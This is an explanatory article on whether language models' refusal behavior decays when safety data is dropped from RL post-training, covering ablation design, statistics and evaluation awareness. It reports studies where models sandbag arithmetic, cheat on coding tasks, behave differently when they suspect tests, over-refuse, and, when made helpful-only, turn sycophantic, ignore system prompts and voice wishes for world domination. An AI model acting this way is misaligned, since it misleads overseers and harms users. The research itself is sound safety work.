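# Removing safety data from reinforcement learning: does a language model's safe behavior decay without upkeep?

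## Post-training mixtures and the question of whether safe behavior lasts

Developers train a large language model in stages, and in some of them they teach it to avoid causing harm. For example, it learns to refuse a request for a nerve-agent recipe but still explain the treaty that bans nerve agents. The prompts, example answers and rewards that teach this are the model's safety data. They usually make up a small share of the training material, and most of the rest covers coding, mathematics, conversation and tool use.

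A removal experiment, which is a kind of ablation, measures the effect of that small share. Researchers train a model twice, once with safety data and once without (or they stop the safety data partway), and compare how the two versions respond to dangerous requests. These experiments bear on the unsettled question of whether safe behavior lasts by itself once a model has acquired it, or needs continual training for as long as other training goes on.

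### From raw text to an assistant

The first stage of training, pretraining, adjusts a model's parameters so that it better predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. Parameters are the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, code and scientific material. A model at this stage continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

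Midtraining continues next-token prediction on a narrower selection of documents. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, place it between pretraining and post-training and note that it usually uses more data than post-training. Developers have used it to strengthen reasoning, coding and knowledge of particular fields, and some now add documents about safe conduct to instill certain values before post-training begins.

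Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers. Many developers then add preference tuning, which trains the model to favor the better of two answers to the same prompt. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the recipe of the open model Olmo 3, uses 2.1 million SFT examples and then 150,000 preference pairs. Reinforcement learning (RL) typically comes last. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training raises the probability of the higher-scoring ones.

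Each stage starts from the parameters the previous stage produced. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports that for the open model OLMo 2, SFT starts from the end of midtraining, preference tuning from the final SFT model, and RL from the final preference-tuned model. RL on algebra problems adjusts largely the same parameters in which SFT stored the habit of refusing, so it might change that habit.

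The order varies, and safety data is not always used in the same run as other training data. Reflection AI trains two models from one midtrained starting point. The "agentic expert" trains on mathematics, coding, terminal use and similar work, and safety is not among its listed domains. The "alignment teacher" trains on safety, accuracy and instruction following. The company then merges the two by distillation, in which a single student model writes answers and is trained to match the teachers' token probabilities. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) instead describes one RL stage that covers reasoning, coding, chat, safety and other areas, followed by distillation from more than ten specialist teachers.

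### Graders

The most common RL method in current open recipes is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the training program compares each answer's score with the group's average. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), one update uses 256 prompts with 16 answers each, or 4,096 scored answers.

In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores each answer, typically as 1 or 0, by running tests on code or comparing a number with the known solution. Many qualities can't be checked this way. For open-ended writing, *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses a reward model, a separate neural network that has learned from examples to predict which answers are better. Developers also use a judge, a language model that scores answers according to written instructions. People use the term RLVR loosely, and NVIDIA applies it to its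 whole mixed stage, including chat and safety.

Safety can be graded with a verifiable check or with a reward model. *AlphaAlign* (2025) uses a verifiable check. Each prompt is labeled harmful or harmless, a small function detects whether the model refused, and the reward depends on whether that matches the label. A reward model instead learns safety from pairs of better and worse answers. In the data for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a safe answer to a harmful prompt ranks above an unsafe one, and a useful answer to a harmless prompt ranks above a refusal.

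### What a mixture weight is

A post-training mixture is the weighted blend of tasks and rewards that a developer uses after pretraining. Take an invented RL batch of 1,000 prompts: 400 coding tasks, 300 mathematics problems, 250 conversations and 50 safety prompts. Safety then has a mixture weight of 5%, and the run as a whole maximizes

total reward = 0.40 × coding + 0.30 × mathematics + 0.25 × conversation + 0.05 × safety,

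where each term is the average reward on that kind of prompt. Omitting safety data sets the last weight to zero. If the batch keeps its size and the other tasks keep their proportions, coding grows to about 421 prompts, mathematics to 316 and conversation to 263. (Whether the freed slots should go to other tasks is one of the design choices that decide how much a comparison can show.)

The weights used in practice are about this size or smaller. Reflection AI fixes safety at 5% of the alignment teacher's RL mixture. In that teacher's SFT data, safety makes up 1.62% of the examples but only 0.18% of the tokens, because the safety examples are short, so a reported share means little without its unit. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists 4,000 safety examples and 822,000 conversational tool-use examples for SFT.

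Even a correct weight does not show how strongly safety data affects the model, because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. Suppose the model answers one harmful prompt 16 times, refusing 15 times and complying once, and the grader gives 1 for a refusal and 0 for compliance. The average score is 0.94. The training program subtracts this average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so each refusal counts +0.26 and the compliant answer counts −3.9, which pushes the model strongly away from that answer. If the model had refused all 16 times, every score would equal the average and the prompt would have no effect on training. For this reason, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* keeps only prompts on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and Reflection AI drops safety tasks that the model already handles reliably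 after SFT.

Safety prompts in an RL mixture therefore mainly correct the model when it behaves unsafely, and have little effect while it behaves safely. The result of removing them depends on whether the model would have behaved unsafely during training.

### The three parts of safety data in RL

The first ingredient is harmful and borderline prompts. Reflection AI's include single requests, longer conversations with at least one harmful turn, jailbreaks (requests disguised to get past the model's refusals) and tasks in which the model controls tools and encounters a dangerous action. Developers often search for prompts on which the current model fails. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's team ran an automated attack on an early version of the model and collected the rewritten prompts that succeeded most often. Borderline prompts are harder to grade. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*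 (2025), an OpenAI paper, separates requests into benign, malicious and dual-use, where the same information can serve legitimate or harmful ends. Its approach rewards the model for giving what help it safely can, with cautions and alternatives, instead of refusing outright.

Reflection AI's judge grades each response as answered, refused or pivoted (steered toward something safe). Refusing or pivoting passes on a harmful prompt, while only answering passes on a harmless one. For a jailbreak, the judge also receives the plain request that the prompt disguises, and for a tool-use task, it receives the unsafe action in question. Without this context, a harmful response to a coded message can look harmless.

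The last part consists of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Without them, a model would score highest by refusing everything. Developers call the refusal of harmless requests, such as a request to explain how to kill a frozen process on a computer, over-refusal. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) sorts these harmless prompts into 18 types, including words with two meanings, figurative language, fictional characters, historical discussion and satire. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses OR-Bench, a collection made by having language models rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that still sound toxic, then keeping those that a model is likely to refuse.

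Reflection AI mixes one harmless prompt with every five harmful ones. At that ratio, the invented batch would have about 42 harmful prompts and 8 harmless lookalikes out of 50. Removing "the safety data" removes both kinds, so the model is no longer trained against either harmful compliance or over-refusal. It could therefore start to refuse too little or too much, and an experiment that counts only harmful answers would miss any increase in over-refusal.

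### Three hypotheses

One possibility is that safe behavior lasts without upkeep, because rewards for mathematics change only how the model does mathematics and leave its handling of dangerous requests as earlier training set it. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) similarly presents reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as a way to improve reasoning without degrading safety.

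Safe behavior may fade when nothing reinforces it. Every update slightly changes parameters that safe behavior shares with other abilities, for reasons unrelated to safety, and without safety prompts in the batch, nothing corrects the effect on safety. Zhao and colleagues start from the concern that a model may quickly lose safety when later training contains little or no safety data, even if that training aims only at general capability.

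The remaining possibility is that other rewards train safe behavior out of the model. If a coding task rewards only finished work, a model that stops because a step is forbidden gets no reward. A habit of finishing regardless of the rules may then carry over to requests the model should decline. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) argues that ordinary task feedback can reinforce violations of stated requirements even without an attacker.

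A formula that Reflection AI borrows from population genetics helps to tell these apart. Let π be the share of a model's answers that show some behavior, L the log-odds of that behavior, ln(π/(1−π)), and g its reward advantage over the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group of answers. Then, approximately,

dL/dt = 2κη · g · π(1−π),

where κη is a constant of the training set-up. Behavior with positive g spreads, behavior with negative g shrinks, and behavior with g near zero stays at its SFT level. Read strictly, the formula favors the self-sustaining hypothesis for a run without safety data: the model never answers a harmful prompt during training, so refusals of such prompts have no reward advantage in either direction. Fading needs something that the formula leaves out, namely side effects of updates made on other prompts. Pushing-out needs a broader behavior, such as stopping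 short of what the user asked, that does appear in the remaining tasks and does score badly there.

Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests when RL begins, and the run then continues without safety data. The hypotheses predict the following.

| Hypothesis | Refusals during the run | If the other tasks change | If safety prompts return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining | Stay near 95, however long the run | No difference | No difference |
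| Fading | Fall gradually, and further in a longer run | Little difference for the same amount of training | A small weight holds the level |
| Pushing-out | Fall at a rate that depends on the other rewards | Large difference; no fall where those rewards are neutral | The weight must be large enough to outweigh the opposing reward |

Training length thus distinguishes self-sustaining behavior from the other two cases, and a change of task mix distinguishes fading from pushing-out. A short run may not distinguish any of them. Under the same reward pressure, the log-odds of refusing initially move about 25 times more slowly in a model that refuses 99% of the time than in one that refuses half the time, because the factor π(1−π), where π is the probability of refusing, is about 0.01 rather than 0.25. A refusal habit that is being pushed out could therefore look stable for a long time. More than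 one hypothesis can also be true at once, for example if jailbreak resistance fades while plain refusals persist.

Decay here means a loss of safe behavior during training that neither rewards nor demonstrates unsafe behavior. Fading is decay by definition. Pushing-out is decay when the reward favors only a general habit, such as finishing the task, but not when it favors the harmful act itself, for instance when a program earns full marks by tampering with its own tests.

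### Refusals and wider dispositions

Developers want a model to refuse dangerous requests, but also to report its own failures, admit uncertainty and not cheat on tasks when nobody is checking. These behaviors may change independently. For example, a model could keep refusing to write malware while learning to claim that broken code works.

Most studies measure refusals. Zhao and colleagues score safety as attack success rate, the share of harmful requests and jailbreaks that get a harmful answer, over nine prompt sets. They count TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, under general usefulness. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the rate of unsafe responses on two prompt sets, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. A judge can label thousands of refusals in an afternoon, but it is much harder to label whether a model is honest about a long piece of work.

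Training data is divided the same way. Reflection AI lists safety as one principle and accuracy, including calibrated confidence, as another, with separate data for each. Removing the safety prompts from such a mixture would leave the accuracy training intact. Reflection AI's agentic expert has no safety tasks among its listed domains, but it still scores zero for correctness when a judge finds that it passed a coding task by cheating. Training runs with "no safety data" can therefore differ considerably in how they train honesty, and a result about refusals is little evidence about honesty.

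### Why the answer matters in practice

Capability training makes up a growing share of post-training. Reflection AI pretrained Beam on 6,144 GPUs in just under four weeks. The main RL run for the agentic expert then used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, at least 1.7 times as much GPU time. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter post for the research institute Epoch AI, call RL environments (tasks with automatic scoring) central to how leading laboratories train, and cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them within a year. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a study of small models, argues that RL should get a larger share of compute as the total budget grows.

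Safety data does not automatically grow with the rest of the training data. NVIDIA observes that as environments multiply, each domain supplies relatively few samples to any one batch, which weakens its learning signal. In the invented batch, doubling the number of prompts for all other tasks while keeping the 50 safety prompts cuts safety's share from 5% to about 2.6%.

What a developer should do depends on which hypothesis is right. If safe behavior sustains itself, one good round of safety training is enough, and later runs can use the safety prompts' share of the batch for other work. If it fades, every later run needs some safety prompts, including runs by outsiders who adapt an open model to their own task without considering safety. If other rewards push it out, the developer should fix the tasks and graders that reward the wrong habit, because extra safety prompts leave the cause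 in place. Adding safety data everywhere as a precaution takes up room in the batch and can produce over-refusal, and Zhao and colleagues warn that training focused on refusals can interfere with general reasoning and instruction following.

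## How an experiment that removes safety data is set up

The two runs of a removal experiment should differ only in their safety data. This is hard because removing prompts from the training mixture also changes the amount of training, the balance among the other tasks and sometimes the effect of the remaining rewards. Any of these changes can reduce refusals.

### What to take out

If researchers remove both the safety prompts and the rules for scoring the answers, they can see what happens to the model's safe behavior when training no longer reinforces it.

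Keeping the prompts and dropping only the safety reward is a different experiment, because some other reward then has to score the answers to those prompts. A reward model for general helpfulness will often prefer the answer that does what the user asked, so training rewards compliance with harmful requests and pushes refusals down. The resulting drop in refusals is poor evidence about whether they would decline simply because safety training stopped. Alternatively, the grader can give every answer to a harmful prompt the same score. Under GRPO, such a prompt has no effect on the model, and the other tasks keep the same number of prompts. This is a cleaner control than deleting the prompts, but it uses computing time on answers that don't change the model.

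Researchers can also remove one component of the safety training at a time. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) does this with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, giving every version the same training budget. One test was AgentDojo, in which a tool-using model encounters planted malicious instructions. Removing the objective that discourages over-refusal raised the attack success rate only from 0.54 to 0.56, but lowered the task success rate from 0.39 to 0.30. The experiment had to measure task success as well as attacks, because the attack results alone would have made this component look almost useless.

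Safety material also appears in data that isn't labeled as safety data. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, found 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT data and the preference data of the open model Olmo 3. A run that drops a dedicated safety set but keeps general-purpose data may therefore still train refusals. To guard against this, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used copies of two public instruction sets, Dolly and Alpaca, that leave out safety-related questions.

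### Shortening the run or refilling the gap

After removing the safety prompts, the researchers can either train for less time or replace the prompts with other data. A shorter run changes both the data and the number of updates. Fraser and colleagues give the example of two datasets of different sizes, trained with the same batch size and number of epochs (passes through the data). The larger one produces more updates, so a difference in safety could come from the content or from the number of updates.

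A compute-matched baseline keeps the amount of training equal, for instance by replacing 5% of a mixture and leaving the rest unchanged, but the replacement data has effects of its own. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Brazilek and Seawell (2026) started from a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters that had learned compassion for animals from synthetic documents during midtraining. They then post-trained it on either general helpfulness data or coding data, and the helpfulness data reduced its compassion more. Replacing safety data with conversations might likewise lower refusals more than replacing it with coding tasks, and the researchers would wrongly attribute the whole drop to the missing safety data. Two removal runs with different replacement data would test for this. If refusals fall equally in both, the choice of replacement data probably matters little.

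Fraser and colleagues tried an unusually neutral filler, the model's own answers. They had Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, and then trained it on those answers. It ended up much less harmful than a copy trained on the datasets' original answers, and only slightly less safe than before fine-tuning. Most of the damage in that experiment therefore came from the new content in those original answers rather than from the fine-tuning process itself.

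### Which model to start from

A researcher can start with a pretrained model or with one that has already learned to refuse. Both experiments could be described as measuring "the effect of removing safety data", but they test different things.

An experiment that starts from a pretrained model tests acquisition, meaning how much safe behavior the safety data teaches. For example, such a model might refuse 30% of harmful requests at first, 95% after RL with safety data, and 35% after RL without it. The 60-point gap measures what the safety data taught. It doesn't measure decay, because the pretrained model had no reliable habit of refusing that it could lose. To test decay, researchers have to start with a model that already refuses reliably, continue training it without safety data, and measure how much of the habit remains.

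A pretrained model may refuse some requests without any safety training. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a post on work done in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programs, describes training pretrained models only on harmless mathematics transcripts. The models also learned to follow instructions on other topics, and some often refused harmful requests, plausibly because pretraining text now contains many conversations in which an AI assistant refuses. If researchers assume a starting refusal rate of zero in an acquisition experiment, they would therefore attribute refusals that came from pretraining to the safety data.

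That starting level is hard to measure because a pretrained model may not follow instructions. Bharadwaj and Kirk asked Olmo 3 checkpoints from pretraining to reason before answering, and the share of outputs in the requested format rose from 0% at the beginning of pretraining to 68% at the end. If a model rambles when asked for a bomb recipe, it has neither refused nor complied in any useful sense. Researchers can briefly train the model on harmless instructions before the first test, but even that may change its refusals.

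*Olmo 3* (2025) includes a released series of models, "RL-Zero", that suits an acquisition test. The series applies RL directly to a pretrained model, with separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following, general tasks and a mix of these. The same split would be useful in a decay experiment, starting from a model that already refuses, because varying the task mix separates fading from pushing-out.

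### Which checkpoints to test

Safety can fall and then recover during a single training run. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026) fine-tuned four small open models on five harmless datasets and tested them after each of five epochs. Harmful answers generally increased during the first two epochs and then declined. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they had begun, so testing only the last checkpoint would have missed most of the decay visible after epoch two.

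Fraser and colleagues, from the same Canadian research group, instead found that harmfulness in their own models either kept rising or rose and then stayed at the higher level. They also cite two earlier studies that disagree on whether longer fine-tuning makes models more or less harmful. How harmfulness changes over the course of fine-tuning is still unsettled, so an experiment should test the starting model, several checkpoints during training and the final model.

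The length of the run matters too. Vennemeyer (*Objective Matters*, 2026) found that the choice of fine-tuning objective has little effect on safety at small training scales but becomes a main cause of differences in robustness to attacks as the scale grows. A small pilot that finds no effect of removing safety data may therefore not predict the result of a large run.

Comparing the two runs also requires a rule for pairing checkpoints. Matching them by number of updates is suited to measuring decay, because each model has then had equal opportunity to change. Vishnubhotla and colleagues prefer to select checkpoints by performance on the training task, on the grounds that a practitioner would most likely deploy the best performer. That makes the comparison more relevant to deployment, but if the run without safety data reaches its best score sooner, the effect of removing the data is mixed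 with the effect of training length. Researchers should choose the rule before they see the safety scores.

### Omission and reversal

A developer can omit safety data, so that the model gets no examples or rewards that concern harmful requests, or reverse it, so that the model gets many that favor complying. Either method can produce a helpful-only model, so the term doesn't specify which one the developer used. Laboratories use helpful-only models to test, for example, how much a model knows about biological weapons when it doesn't refuse to answer.

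*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* shows that reversing a model's safe behavior can change its other behavior too. The researchers trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open Qwen models to comply with harmful prompts, using SFT and then RL, and mixed in mathematics problems to preserve general ability. The models developed some emergent misalignment (bad behavior in areas far from the training task), which generally grew with more training. Haiku often expressed a wish for enhanced capabilities. The models also became sycophantic. They often kept complying when a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) told them to refuse, and they very often expressed regret about their harmful answers when a user asked about them.

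Existing helpful-only models had similar faults to differing degrees. Jinx, a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B, recommended crimes to users, and its outputs sometimes included wishes for world domination. A helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused some harmful requests. The developers have not published how they trained these models, so the reasons for the differences are unknown.

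These results are not evidence of decay, because reversal trains the model to act harmfully. A model that receives thousands of examples of an assistant helping with crimes can learn something general about what kind of assistant it is, and removing safety data adds no such examples. In a control from the same study, the researchers repeated the SFT stage with the same amount of harmless data in place of the compliance data. The models still complied with few harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment, so the compliance data caused the wider changes, not the extra training.

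That control is also a small experiment in leaving out safety data, and its result supports the view that safe behavior lasts without upkeep. But it covers only SFT, and a long RL run could weaken safe behavior more.

Reversal can produce models that refuse about equally rarely but behave differently in other ways. The researchers trained further versions on questions and answers about a written helpful-only character, in some cases adding synthetic documents that describe it. These versions complied with harmful requests about as readily as the first ones but showed less emergent misalignment and less regret.

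### Calculating the decay that removal causes

Refusals may drift even in a run that keeps its safety data, because the other tasks also change the model. The drop in the run without safety data therefore overstates or understates the effect of removal. The quantity of interest is a difference between two changes:

decay caused by removal = (end − start, without safety data) − (end − start, with safety data kept).

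Take an invented case in which both runs begin from the same saved model and the researchers test each on 500 harmful prompts.

| Run | Refusals at start | Refusals at end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety data kept | 95% | 94% | −1 point |
| Safety data removed | 95% | 88% | −7 points |

The result is −7 − (−1) = −6, so removing the safety data lowered refusal by 6 points. Equivalently, harmful answers doubled, from 6% of prompts to 12%. Retention, the share of an earlier gain that survives later training, is a different measure and requires also testing the model from before it learned to refuse.

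The 6 points carry some uncertainty, since another 500 prompts would have given slightly different percentages. For two independent percentages the standard error is

√(0.94 × 0.06 / 500 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 500) ≈ 0.018,

or about 1.8 points. An approximate 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 9.5 points. The starting score adds nothing to the error here, because both runs share it and it cancels. If the runs had started from two separately trained models, the researchers would have to measure both starting levels, and the standard error would grow to about 2.3 points.

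Using the same 500 prompts for both runs usually makes the estimate more precise. Suppose 20 prompts get a harmful answer from both final models, 40 only from the model without safety data, and 10 only from the model that kept it. The percentages are the same as before, but the standard error falls to about 1.4 points, because prompts on which the models agree no longer add noise.

These figures include only the variation from sampling prompts, not the variation between training runs, which can be larger. Fraser and colleagues trained each of their models five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines chance events such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four epochs on Dolly gave harmful answers to 73% of test prompts with one seed and 82% with another. That 9-point difference is larger than the whole effect in the invented example.

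Adding training runs reduces the effect of chance differences between runs, while adding test prompts does not. If refusal rates differed between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, the gap between one run with safety data and one without would have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points from chance alone. Averaging five runs of each kind would reduce this to about 1.9. Researchers often skip repeat runs because of the cost, which is considerable for a large RL run. Fraser and colleagues nevertheless argue that five runs of one model can be worth more than single runs of five models.

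### Judges that misread the answers

Subtracting one run's score from the other's cancels errors that affect both runs alike, but not errors that depend on what the model trained on. For example, a judge that mistakes a few refusals for compliance lowers both scores by roughly the same amount, so the gap hardly changes.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found an error of this kind in models that they had fine-tuned on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The models learned to reply with a single letter, even when a prompt asked for something dangerous. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, measured harmfulness rose from 27% to 49%, and much of that rise may reflect lost fluency rather than lost safety. A run that replaces safety data with short-answer tasks could produce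 the same error. The researchers recommend always measuring perplexity, which is how improbable the text is under a reference language model, alongside any safety score.

The choice of test prompts can also reverse a conclusion. The same team combined 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections. After fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics, their larger Llama model was safer than the original on one collection (SORRY-Bench) and less safe on another (BeaverTails-Intent). For the smallest model, the scores from two judges often moved in opposite directions during training. Llama Guard checks for harmful content, while SORRY-Bench's own judge checks whether the model fulfilled the request.

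Fraser and colleagues show that a response can count as fulfilling a request without being harmful. One test prompt asks for insults to use on a mother-in-law at Easter dinner. A fine-tuned Llama model replied with a rambling sentence about the economy, and the SORRY-Bench judge counted it as fulfilling the request. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, increased average harmfulness in the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. Repeated tests of the same model gave different scores, and the spread was wider after fine-tuning than before, so error bars from the starting model would understate the noise in the final model's scores.

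### Refusal scores that hide over-refusal

Removing safety data can also raise over-refusal, which a test with only harmful requests cannot detect. Suppose both runs end at 94% refusal on harmful prompts, but the run without safety data refuses 30% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 10% for the run that kept its safety data. The formula gives a decay of zero, even though the model trained without safety data is much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

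To detect over-refusal, researchers can apply the same formula to harmless prompts. XSTest, a common collection, contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts, which suits their question but cannot reveal over-refusal. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) instead uses ordinary requests from Alpaca, and a judge sorts each response into helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. The two middle categories matter because a model can comply without giving the user anything useful, or can help with part of a harmless task and decline the rest.

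### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect when it is being tested. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, so if this ability changes during training, measured safety may change even though the model's behavior with real users stays the same.

Olmo 3 provides good evidence because its developers publish checkpoints throughout training. Bharadwaj and Kirk build on an earlier study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which compared the 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1. Both have the same training data, but Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RLVR. With the extra training, the model roughly doubled how often it mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. Between 3% and 6% of answers mentioned this, and in those answers the model refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage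 points more often than in the rest.

Bharadwaj and Kirk then tested ten checkpoints from the RLVR stage on 444 harmful prompts, with eight answers to each. Remarks about being tested became about 1.5 times as common on average during the stage, and 2 to 2.5 times as common on Fortress, a set of relatively realistic prompts. Some prompts invite both suspicion and refusal, which could create a false link between the two, so Bharadwaj and Kirk compared suspicious and unsuspicious answers to the same Fortress question. The extra refusals associated with suspicion broadly increased during RLVR, but the estimates varied widely between checkpoints.

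A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort a removal experiment in either direction. If a long RL run makes the model more suspicious, it will refuse more in the final test, which hides decay. Removing safety data could have the opposite effect, because that data may teach suspicion. In Olmo 3's SFT set, 21% of the example answers to the shared safety prompts contained a remark about being tested, because another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote them. Without such examples, a model might refuse less often in tests while treating real users as before, and the researchers would mistake this for decay.

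At the rates in the Goodfire study, the distortion is small. If 6% of answers mention a test and the refusal rate among them is 18 points higher, the overall refusal rate is about 1.1 points too high, compared with the 6-point gap in the invented example. However, this counts only the suspicion that a model writes down. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six open models. In every model, classifiers on at least one layer distinguished test prompts from ordinary user prompts well above chance, yet a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test. In Olmo 3 the signal was already present after pretraining, grew stronger during SFT and then stayed stable, so a removal experiment that starts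 from an SFT model starts with the signal already present.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not always refuse. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognizing a test, mentioning it and acting on it.

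Broader behavioral tests have the same problem. In the helpful-only study, the researchers tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 would deliberately do badly on arithmetic when doing well would interfere with a goal it had been given. The helpful-only version did this much more often than the ordinary version, which often identified the setup as a test and rejected it. The gap between the two versions therefore combines a difference in willingness to underperform with a difference in how they respond to a suspected test, and the scores alone cannot separate them.

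## How much safety data a mixture needs, and at which stage

Experiments on the amount of safety data go back to 2022. The early ones started from pretrained models, so they measured how models acquire safe behavior. By 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were running comparisons on the post-training of near-commercial models. These comparisons come closer to testing whether safe behavior decays.

### Training on helpfulness alone

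*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained assistants with RLHF. In this method, people compare two answers to the same prompt, a preference model (a kind of reward model) learns to predict their choices, and RL trains the assistant to write answers that the preference model scores highly. The team collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately. For harmlessness, crowdworkers wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and picked the more harmful of two replies. The team reversed these choices for training, so the less harmful reply counted as the better one.

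The researchers trained one type of model on the helpfulness comparisons alone and another on both the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up from the same company, reports that the model trained on both was significantly more harmless. The helpful-only model was not trained to assist with crimes; it just received no harmlessness data. The gap between the two shows that the helpfulness comparisons taught less harmlessness than the harmlessness comparisons did. It doesn't show whether a model that has learned to be harmless becomes less so when the safety data is removed.

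Bai and colleagues report that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. KL divergence measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved. On that relation, doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the divergence, so a model trained hard on any reward ends up far from where it started. This bears indirectly on decay, because the fading hypothesis holds that such movement wears down safe behavior.

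### Six amounts of safety data in Llama 2

In 2023 Meta varied the amount of safety data in smaller steps while developing Llama 2-Chat, its openly released assistant. The developers kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples, so safety data made up at most about a tenth of the mixture.

It is not entirely clear how Meta trained the six variants. Meta places the experiment in the RLHF stage but gives its recipe for SFT, which is to fine-tune the pretrained model for two epochs. Meta counted its RL runs in iterations (200 to 400 of them) rather than epochs, so the variants almost certainly learned from example answers. Humans cannot have written all of these, because Meta's annotators produced only 27,540 examples for SFT. Many may have come from rejection sampling, an early form of Meta's RLHF in which the model writes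 several answers, a reward model picks the best, and the model then trains on that answer much as in SFT. That would explain why Meta gives an SFT recipe for an experiment in the RLHF stage.

Meta graded the variants with two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. As the share of safety data grew, the mean safety score rose strongly and the least safe answers gradually disappeared. The mean helpfulness score stayed level, which Meta attributes to the large amount of helpfulness data already in the mixture.

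| Safety set used | Approximate examples | Share of mixture | Asked for "spicy" jokes for a comedy roast | Asked, while playing a pizza lover, to go out for a slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | Gives insults | Accepts |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% | Gives an insult with a caution | Accepts |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1.1% | Gives an insult with a caution | Accepts |
| 25% | 25,000 | 2.7% | Declines, offers mild jokes | Accepts |
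| 50% | 50,000 | 5.3% | Declines | Plays along |
| 100% | 100,000 | 10% | Declines | Declines and lectures the user |

The model began to refuse the roast prompt when safety data made up between 1% and 3% of the mixture. Only the variant trained with the full safety set treated the word "abomination" in the pizza prompt as a problem, and the helpfulness score of its answer fell from 0.81 to 0.04. Such cases barely change an average over a large set of ordinary prompts. On Meta's helpfulness test set, false refusals rose from 1 to 8, which is about 0.05% of prompts. On 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for the sweet called Christmas crack, they rose from 15% to 27%. The starting figure of 15% suggests that pretraining text or the helpfulness data had already taught the model to refuse some things.

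The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of removing safety data. Meta did not match the amount of training, so the variant with all the safety data trained on about 11% more examples than the variant with none. Meta also graded the models with its own reward models, and the safety reward model's preferences matched those of human raters on only 64.5% of pairs in Meta's safety test set (94.3% where raters had called one answer significantly better). Averages over many prompts are more reliable than single scores. Neither weakness is likely to explain a strong, steady rise in safety, but they make the exact shape of the curve uncertain.

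Meta also compared two intermediate checkpoints of Llama 2-Chat, one trained with adversarial prompts during RL and one without. Both came after SFT, which included demonstrations of safe answers. The checkpoint trained with adversarial prompts scored higher on safety and gave fewer of the worst answers, without a visible loss of helpfulness. This is closer to a test of decay, because Meta had observed that the model generalized from the SFT demonstrations early on. But the comparison includes no safety score for the model before RL, so the checkpoint without adversarial prompts may have lost some of what SFT taught, or it may have learned nothing more.

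Meta's final reward formula used the safety score for any prompt tagged as risky and for any answer whose safety score fell below 0.15. If the earlier checkpoint was trained with the same rule, its training still penalized unsafe answers to ordinary prompts, so leaving out the adversarial prompts removed only part of the safety training.

### Proportion, content and over-refusal

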